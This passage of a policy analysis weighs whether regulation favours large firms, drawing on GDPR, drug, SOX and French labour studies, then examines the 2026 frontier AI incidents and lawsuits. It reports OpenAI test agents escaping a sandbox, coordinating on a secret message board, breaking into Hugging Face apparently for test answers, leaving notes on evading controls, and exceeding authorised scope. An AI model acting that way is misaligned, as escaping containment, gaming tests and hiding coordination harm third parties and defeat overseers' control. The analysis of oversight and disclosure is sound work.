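Websites preferred the large vendors, perhaps because those vendors had better products or seemed legally safer. Visitors' refusal to give consent to unfamiliar companies does not explain the shift, because the index rose by 25 points both at sites with consent-request software and at sites without it. A vague law can therefore lead customers to favour a large company, even if that company's compliance costs are no lower than a small rival's.

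The table shows the changes from the period before the law.

| Kind of vendor | Vendors per site, 1 week after | Vendors per site, 27 weeks after | Concentration, 1 week after | Concentration, 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Visitor statistics | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
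| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

By the end of 2018 the increase in concentration had almost disappeared, except in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most. Websites may have gone back to their old vendors because regulators imposed no fines in this industry until December 2020. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the law, so a return to the old level may hide a lasting reduction.

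When the French regulator did impose fines, the large ones went to large companies. It fined Google €100 million in 2020 and €150 million in 2022, but fined the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000.

Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A company with €1 billion in worldwide revenue could be fined €40 million, which is 80% of its EU revenue if it earns €50 million there, but 5% if it earns €800 million there. The AI Act's maximum fine also depends on worldwide revenue, so a newcomer with few European customers has more reason than an established supplier to stay out of Europe.

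### Apps, profits and the cost of data

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, report a much larger effect. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47%. Apps launched after the law had more users on average, as one would expect if higher costs made apps for small audiences unprofitable.

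A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed most of the missing apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. In late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from the store in a single day. Apple's store had no comparable drop, though the GDPR applied there too.

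The reply is persuasive about the apps that disappeared, but less so about the fall in new ones, which it attributes to stricter reviews and changes in the store's search results without measuring either. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business. The law probably drove out some apps, but far fewer than a third.

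Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. This is a projection, because their data end 17 months after the GDPR took effect, and it assumes the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps.

The effect on profits is also uncertain. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies with different exposure to European markets, before and after 2018. Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not, which suggests that the law raised their costs without driving away customers.

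An earlier version of the analysis found that profits fell by 4.6% at large IT companies and about 12% at small ones, according to Tech Monitor. Both figures are well above the later average of 2.1%, so the revisions may also have changed the gap between large and small companies. Frey and Presidente explain in *The GDPR effect* that the earlier method treated every year from 2018 onwards alike. It therefore could not separate the one-off expense of preparing for the law from costs that recur every year.

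*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has the best evidence on costs by company size. It compares companies that operated only in the EU with similar American ones, using a global cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of companies from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing.

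Demirer and colleagues then inferred how much the law had added to the cost of data. In their model, a company's ratio of computing to stored data is proportional to

((1 + λ) × p_d / p_c)^σ

where p_d and p_c are the prices of storage and computing, λ is the extra cost of data under the law, and σ measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. They estimate σ at between 0.32 and 0.44 before the law. If σ is 0.4, a λ of 22% raises the ratio by about 8%. They worked backwards from the observed ratios to λ, assuming that computing technology would otherwise have followed the same trend in Europe as in the United States.

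λ averaged 22% and fell steadily with company size, from 29% for the smallest fifth to 14% for the largest. The estimate covers only costs that rise with the amount of data, so fixed costs don't explain this gap. Small companies seem to have also paid more per unit of data, perhaps because they had less expertise in complying.

The 22% increase in the cost of data had little effect on companies' total costs because data is a small part of what they spend. For software companies, the cost of data rose by 28%, which raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3%. Data and computing make up about 12% of these companies' total costs, so total costs rose by about 0.6%. In manufacturing, total costs rose by 0.08%.

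Those figures leave out fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys in which compliance cost small and medium-sized businesses $1.7 million and large ones $70 million. Facebook reportedly hired about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the law, according to a VoxEU column. Compliance costs grow with company size, so they are not strictly fixed. But a large company often has far more than 41 times the revenue of a small one, in which case $70 million is a smaller share of its revenue.

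### Medicines

Drug regulation is the clearest case of rules helping large companies. A company has to pay for the trials required since 1962 whether the medicine sells well or badly. Suppose the extra trials cost $20 million. A company that could earn $200 million by selling the medicine nationwide would still go ahead, while one that expected to earn $15 million would drop it.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used trends in British research productivity to estimate what would have happened to American companies without the FDA's rules. Companies with small research budgets suffered "devastating" losses in research productivity. Those with the largest budgets apparently benefited overall because their sales rose, presumably as fewer competing medicines reached the market.

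Britain is an imperfect comparison. Peltzman pointed out that British companies also sold medicines in America, so the American rules affected their research too. That would make the damage to American companies look smaller than it was. Other changes that affected only American companies could distort the result in either direction.

Stern and Rogers' findings on medical devices support the same conclusion. Small companies were less often first with a new type of device, and they responded most when the FDA relaxed its rules.

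### Rules with a size threshold

Exempting small companies from a rule can protect them, but it also gives companies a reason to stay small. After several large accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers to assess the company's controls against errors and fraud in its accounts, and an outside auditor to check their assessment. Companies could delay complying if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million.

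*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) uses that threshold as a natural experiment, comparing companies just above and just below it, which are otherwise much alike. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which was one aim of the law. But compliance was costly, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company outgrew its exemption from the auditor's check. Fees then generally levelled off, which suggests that the increase was lasting. For a company with a float of $75 million, $219,000 a year is about 0.3% of the float. A company with a hundred times the float could pay ten times as much and still spend only about 0.03% of its float each year.

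The threshold can also affect how a company raises money. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) argues that a company with a float just below $75 million has a reason to borrow instead of issuing new shares, because new shares would increase its float. Paying out cash to shareholders or investing less would also keep the float down. These choices can slow a company's growth, so the exemption can hold back some of the small companies it was meant to help.

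French employment law has the same effect on a much larger scale. Many of its rules apply once a company has 50 employees, and companies cluster just below that number. In the 2016 revision of *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen use data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules cost companies above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

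Suppose a company has 49 employees and pays each €40,000 a year. Hiring one more would bring its payroll to €2 million and add a cost of 2.3% of that, or €46,000. The fiftieth employee would therefore cost €86,000 in the first year, more than twice as much as the forty-ninth, and many owners would rather turn down work than make that hire.

The economy loses output when productive companies stay too small. The revised *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* puts the loss at 3.4% of GDP in its main case and 1.3% if wages adjust freely. An earlier version, using data from 2002 to 2007, put it below 1% with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones, so the size of the loss is far from settled.

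In the earlier version of their paper, Garicano and colleagues found that small firms gained most from the rules, while workers lost most and large firms lost somewhat. Small firms probably gained because firms above the threshold hire fewer people, which holds down wages and lets small firms hire more cheaply without having to follow the rules. The threshold reverses the pattern that the fixed-cost argument predicts, though it also causes large losses.

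### The burden on medium-sized companies

Studies of single laws can mislead if small companies escape most of the others. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured the burden of all American regulation together. They used records of the occupations in each workplace and descriptions of each occupation's tasks to estimate the share of a company's wage bill that pays for compliance work. From 2002 to 2014 the average share was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined such work. In 2014 the total reached at least $239 billion.

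Mid-sized companies spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. In the published version of their paper, Trebbi and Zhang find that this share is about 47% greater at companies with around 500 employees than at the smallest companies. If the smallest companies spent 1% of their wages on compliance, a company with 500 employees would spend about 1.5%. The share falls again above that size.

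Both effects probably contribute. Exemptions protect the smallest companies, and the largest can spread their fixed costs over more workers. A company with 500 employees is too large for most of the exemptions but still too small to benefit much from spreading its costs.

The estimate has two omissions, and correcting them might support the critics of regulation. It leaves out payments to outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, whom small companies may rely on more because they can't employ their own. A Cato Institute summary of the research cites surveys that put these payments at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so including them would probably not close a 47% gap. A more serious problem is that the records cover only companies that exist. The low compliance costs recorded for small companies therefore don't reflect any company that a rule stopped someone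 from founding.

### When rules entrench incumbents

A rule is most likely to protect incumbents when each product has to pass an expensive test and no company is exempt, as with medicines. Vague duties add to incumbents' advantage because large companies can afford lawyers to interpret them, and customers who are unsure what the law requires may choose the best-known supplier. If legislators exempt small companies, those just above the threshold are at a disadvantage instead.

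Even a costly rule may not change who leads a market if the cost is a small part of companies' spending or if regulators don't enforce it. A higher chance of a fine seems to improve security the most, but the temporary rise in concentration among web vendors might have lasted longer if regulators had imposed fines in 2018. Regulators can ease this conflict between security and competition by explaining what they expect and investigating the largest companies first.

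The California and New York laws are unlikely to entrench large developers, because they exempt smaller ones from the most demanding duties. A company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold resembles the medium-sized companies in the American wage data, but a safety framework costs little relative to that revenue.

The European rules have more in common with the GDPR. They have no revenue exemption, protecting model weights is expensive for developers of any size, and the requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity is vague. The GDPR's effect on web vendors also suggests that banks, hospitals and software companies may choose a large developer's model because they expect the developer to have fewer problems with the Commission. A small developer could then lose customers even if it complied fully.

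Computing costs limit how much such rules could favour large AI developers. Most would-be entrants cannot afford to train a frontier model, whatever the law requires. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory spends 60% of its budget on computing and 5% on security and testing. A law that doubled its spending on security and testing would raise its total costs by 5%, slightly less than the 6% increase caused by a 10% rise in the price of computing.

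Frontier AI has so few developers that losing even one could make the market much more concentrated. If five developers had equal market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration would be 2,000. If one left and the others divided its customers equally, the index would rise by 500 points to 2,500, which is 20 times the increase among web vendors after the GDPR.

The AI Act's security duty is therefore most likely to strengthen incumbents by driving out labs that can raise the money to train a frontier model but have little revenue to pay for its security.

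## What frontier developers have done since the duties began

Frontier developers made their largest known safety changes of 2026 after their own models broke into other organisations' computers. No fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or under SB 53 was publicly known by early December, so developers have at most been responding to the prospect of one. The effect of that prospect is hard to separate from the effects of the incidents, investigations and lawsuits, which all came within about five months.

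### The attack that no reporting rule covered

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test OpenAI ran to measure how well its models could hack. The company switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated test environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

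Early accounts described one agent, but Mission Local reports that outside investigators later found about 1,200 agents using a secret message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, looked only at 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it had handled the warning signs. We therefore can't tell from their report whether a stronger incentive would have made the company act sooner.

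California's reporting rule did not apply because, as KQED explains, SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". So OpenAI could have kept quiet without risking a fine for failing to report. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

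Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill that was vetoed, would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill would at least have required yearly outside audits. An auditor might have noticed that the sandbox had a way out, though only if the audit included test environments.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

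Bonta relied on laws much older than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under each and none under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state might still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

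According to the complaint, OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. No court has ruled on these allegations.

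Some of this conduct might violate SB 53, which penalizes developers for breaking their own safety frameworks or making false statements about catastrophic risk. A violation can cost up to $1 million, compared with the $2,500 per defendant per violation that IBTimes UK says Bonta is seeking. He may have preferred the older laws because they don't require him to prove that a broken policy was part of OpenAI's published framework, or that a misleading statement concerned catastrophic risk.

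The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would total $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled. If 240,000 customers were misled, the two defendants' penalties would total $1.2 billion, which equals the maximum European fine for a company of that size.

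Bonta is also asking for remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not offer. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and build secure test environments. He also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If these claims succeed, a vague safety framework will protect a developer much less than SB 53's text suggests.

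OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. He said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, which the state disputes. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the accusation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages.

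OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 incidents, and Bonta then used it as evidence against the company in the lawsuit. Another developer might conclude that it should count fewer incidents or describe them less clearly. The state can reduce that temptation by treating concealment more harshly than candour, and its accusation of stonewalling does give developers some reason to be candid.

### Other investigations and lawsuits

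OpenAI was already under investigation in California before the suit. Attorney General Bonta served the subpoena at the end of September, after announcing a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In August, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, they were especially concerned about notes an agent had left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's controls. They also asked about any earlier case in which an OpenAI agent had broken into a system.

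The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the whole industry. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which would mean the disclosure did not prompt it. The FTC had already demanded information from large technology companies in 2025, but Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) says that inquiry concerned chatbot companions and the protection of minors.

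Several other suits concern chatbots' effects on their users. Florida sued in June 2026, and its Attorney General's Office wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harms it attributes to a quest to win the "AI arms race". Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Reuters counts more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These cases give OpenAI a reason to spend on protecting users. That work does little to keep an agent inside a sandbox and may compete with containment for staff.

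In Europe, the Commission sent its first binding requests for information around the end of August, after most of the summer's pauses had begun. It is unclear how far its powers extend to models still under test. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, but Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Hugging Face attack involved two models under test, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If OpenAI was already selling the other in the EU, it would have a weaker argument that the exclusion covered the whole test. If the exclusion does cover unreleased models, the Act's fines give developers little reason to contain those models until they are ready to sell them.

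The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks, OpenAI treated it as the company's first model with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the violation and that the Attorney General's office said it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case shows that outsiders can establish little under a law that lets each developer write its own framework, because only the state can demand internal evidence, and it need not say whether it has.

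### Why developers paused

The table sets the main legal events beside what companies did. The last column is a judgment about the main reason for each decision.

| Date | Legal event | Company decision | Likeliest main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | EU publishes its code of practice; duties begin on 2 August | OpenAI says it will sign the code | Legal duty |
| August 2025 | First days of the EU duties | OpenAI releases GPT-5 on 7 August | Competition and readiness |
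| January–February 2026 | SB 53 takes effect; Midas Project alleges a breach | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition, by its own account |
| July 2026 | EU fining power is days away | OpenAI pauses an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox | Incident |
| August 2026 | EU fining power begins; 15 attorneys general write to OpenAI | OpenAI pauses some work on its Astra model, then part of its training | Incident and the model's cyber abilities |
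| 21 August 2026 | State officials have said SB 53 did not cover the attack | OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53 | Incident and political pressure |
| Late August 2026 | Commission sends its first binding requests | Anthropic discloses that it paused riskier training | Incident |
| 16 September 2026 | California is investigating | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing incidents | Political and legal pressure |
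| Late September 2026 | California serves its subpoena; FTC confirms its probe | OpenAI pauses more training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Incident and failed internal tests |
| October–November 2026 | Eight states sue, then California | OpenAI points to stronger safeguards | Too early to tell |
| December 2026 | New York's fines are weeks away | No major decision clearly linked to them | — |

In July, OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub, according to KQED. It announced the pause the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which involved a different model. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, and SB 53 did not cover incidents of this kind, which leaves other legal threats to explain the pause. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that had broken into Hugging Face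 in the same way would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal criminal law. A company that can't control its agents has reason to fear prosecution and lawsuits even without an AI law.

In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, which it thought might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. On 18 August, according to Axios, it said it had also halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

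The threat of a fine under SB 53 could hardly justify such a pause. Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year and its next model will add 10%. If a two-week pause delays that model by two weeks, it costs about $154 million in revenue, far more than California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. The largest European fine, $1.2 billion in this example, would justify the pause if pausing made that fine about 13 percentage points less likely. That is conceivable, given that the Commission had just gained its powers. But OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to stop, which didn't depend on regulation. Bonta alleges that swarms of agents had broken into the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

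Anthropic's pause followed a similar pattern. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The pause could not have been a response to the Commission's first requests, which came within days of the post, because it had already lasted weeks. Anthropic had disclosed its own models' break-ins a month before the post.

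The legal explanation is more plausible for OpenAI's disclosure framework of 16 September. By then the attorneys general had demanded its records, Mission Local had reported that members of Congress were also demanding them with little success, and Bonta was investigating. According to Reuters, OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", though public criticism could also have led to that promise. Two months later, Bonta accused the company of withholding details of incidents it knew about, so the promise may not have changed much in practice.

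The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused more of its work in late September after an agent in a training run got past its internet controls. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the most direct evidence in 2026 of a developer giving up a planned release date over safety. The subpoena arrived a day or two after the report, so it can't have caused the decision, although the investigation might have contributed. Customer demand is another possible explanation, because a business that gives an agent access to its files has little use for one that ignores its limits.

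These pauses suggest that the incidents came first and that the companies had strong reasons of their own to respond, but they don't show that OpenAI would have behaved the same way without any law. They are weaker evidence about the months before July, when spending more on containment might have prevented the attack. By July, the AI Act had required adequate cybersecurity for almost a year without any possibility of a fine, and SB 53 had been in force for six months. Neither law prevented the breaches, though nobody knows how many others they did prevent.

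### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to better protect the whole development process against models that try to get around internal controls.

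OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not an agent that took over OpenAI's own systems without affecting anyone else's, even though a takeover like that might be the best warning of an attack on outsiders.

A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had asked Governor Newsom to avoid duplicating the European code of practice, which it intended to sign. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also warned at the time that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs of compliance. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's new proposal could become a regulatory "moat" against smaller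 competitors if the requirements eventually applied to them, though he also thought the protections might be necessary.

The law would give OpenAI little protection from smaller competitors as long as SB 53's strictest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. OpenAI had more obvious reasons to make the request. It had already begun paying for better monitoring, so a law that required the same of its large rivals would cost it little extra and stop them from gaining an advantage by doing less. Supporters of penalties want a law to have this effect, but OpenAI had begun spending because of the incident, before the law required it.

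### How much security costs

OpenAI has described its security spending but has not given a figure. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said stronger standards for training and evaluation had taken "substantial engineering work", needed "meaningful compute" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI also promised to invest "significantly more" in intervening quickly when agents misbehave.

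The word "delays" is the most informative because it confirms that security and speed compete for the same engineers and computing power. A penalty that raised security spending would therefore probably slow development too, even without imposing a waiting period. But OpenAI made these statements while it was being criticised for spending too little, so it had a reason to emphasise the burden.

Nobody outside the company can judge the increase described in a statement like OpenAI's without knowing the starting budget. A security budget that doubled could have gone from $20 million to $40 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. It could also have become a smaller share of total spending if spending on computing tripled in the same year.

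### Release dates in August 2025 and in Europe

The EU's exemption for models on the market before 2 August 2025 gave developers a reason to release early. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model of the year, on 7 August, both too late to qualify. If either company had valued the exemption highly, it would presumably have tried to release its model a few days earlier.

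This is evidence that two leading developers didn't rush, but it doesn't rule out that others did. Opus 4.1 was also an update of a model Anthropic had released in May, so the company may have expected the exemption to cover it anyway. OpenAI had already said it would sign the code of practice, and a company that planned to follow the code from the start had less to gain from the two-year grace period.

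A count of releases just before and after the cut-off would not show whether the exemption affected their timing, because developers release models every few weeks and react to one another. Three releases in the last week of July might reflect the exemption, or two companies hurrying to respond to a third.

The best-known cases of companies holding AI products back from Europe predate these duties and concern other laws. In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold several new features, including its AI tools, because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The next month, Meta told Axios that it would not release in the EU a new Llama model that could handle images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main difficulty was complying with the GDPR when training on Europeans' data.

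The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue and the Digital Markets Act up to 10%, both more than the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models allow. The two cases make it plausible that a developer would withhold a model from Europe over the AI Act, but a company that blames a law for a delay may also be trying to get the law changed. Limited releases such as that of Anthropic's Mythos are not evidence of the effect of European fines. Mythos was absent from the European market at first, but most Americans could not use it either.

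### What would make a real test possible

The effect of penalties is hard to measure because there are hardly any developers that don't face them but otherwise resemble those that do. The leading American developers all sell in Europe and have revenues far above California's threshold, and they all learned of the Hugging Face attack at the same time. A Chinese developer that sells nothing in the EU is a poor comparison because it has different customers and a different government.

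Comparing each model's release dates in different places would work better. Researchers could record how many days after its American release each model reached the EU, and do the same for Britain, a similar market outside the EU. Suppose the average European delay rose from 5 days before August 2026 to 20 days afterwards, while the British delay rose from 4 days to 9. The European delay would have grown by 10 days more than the British one, which would suggest that the EU's power to impose fines added about 10 days. With only a few dozen models, one unusual release could change the result, and the method would miss any delay that affected every country equally.

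Release dates are public, but developers would have to supply the dates on which testing began, testers approved the model and managers chose a launch date. Testing probably determined the launch date if approval usually came the day before, but not if it came two months earlier. A regulator could collect these dates from developers in confidence, along with the reason they recorded for each postponement at the time, before anyone had to defend it in public.

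Security spending needs a consistent definition. Each year, a developer could report its staff and spending on protecting weights, containing models under test and preventing misuse by customers, with the spending in each area given as a share of its total spending. It would also need to give figures from before the duties began. A thief would learn very little from these totals about how the defences work.

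Incident counts are misleading without the number of test runs. OpenAI's 80 losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 runs and much less so in 10 million. A company that tests more will find more incidents, so a rising count could reflect greater care. Developers should therefore report incidents per test run, separating those that stayed inside the company from those that reached someone else's computers.

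If the California case goes to trial, Bonta's lawyers can seek the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed the irregular activity in May and decided to continue testing. Unlike a survey of budgets, those messages could show whether anyone mentioned a possible fine, a rival's release or the cost of stopping.
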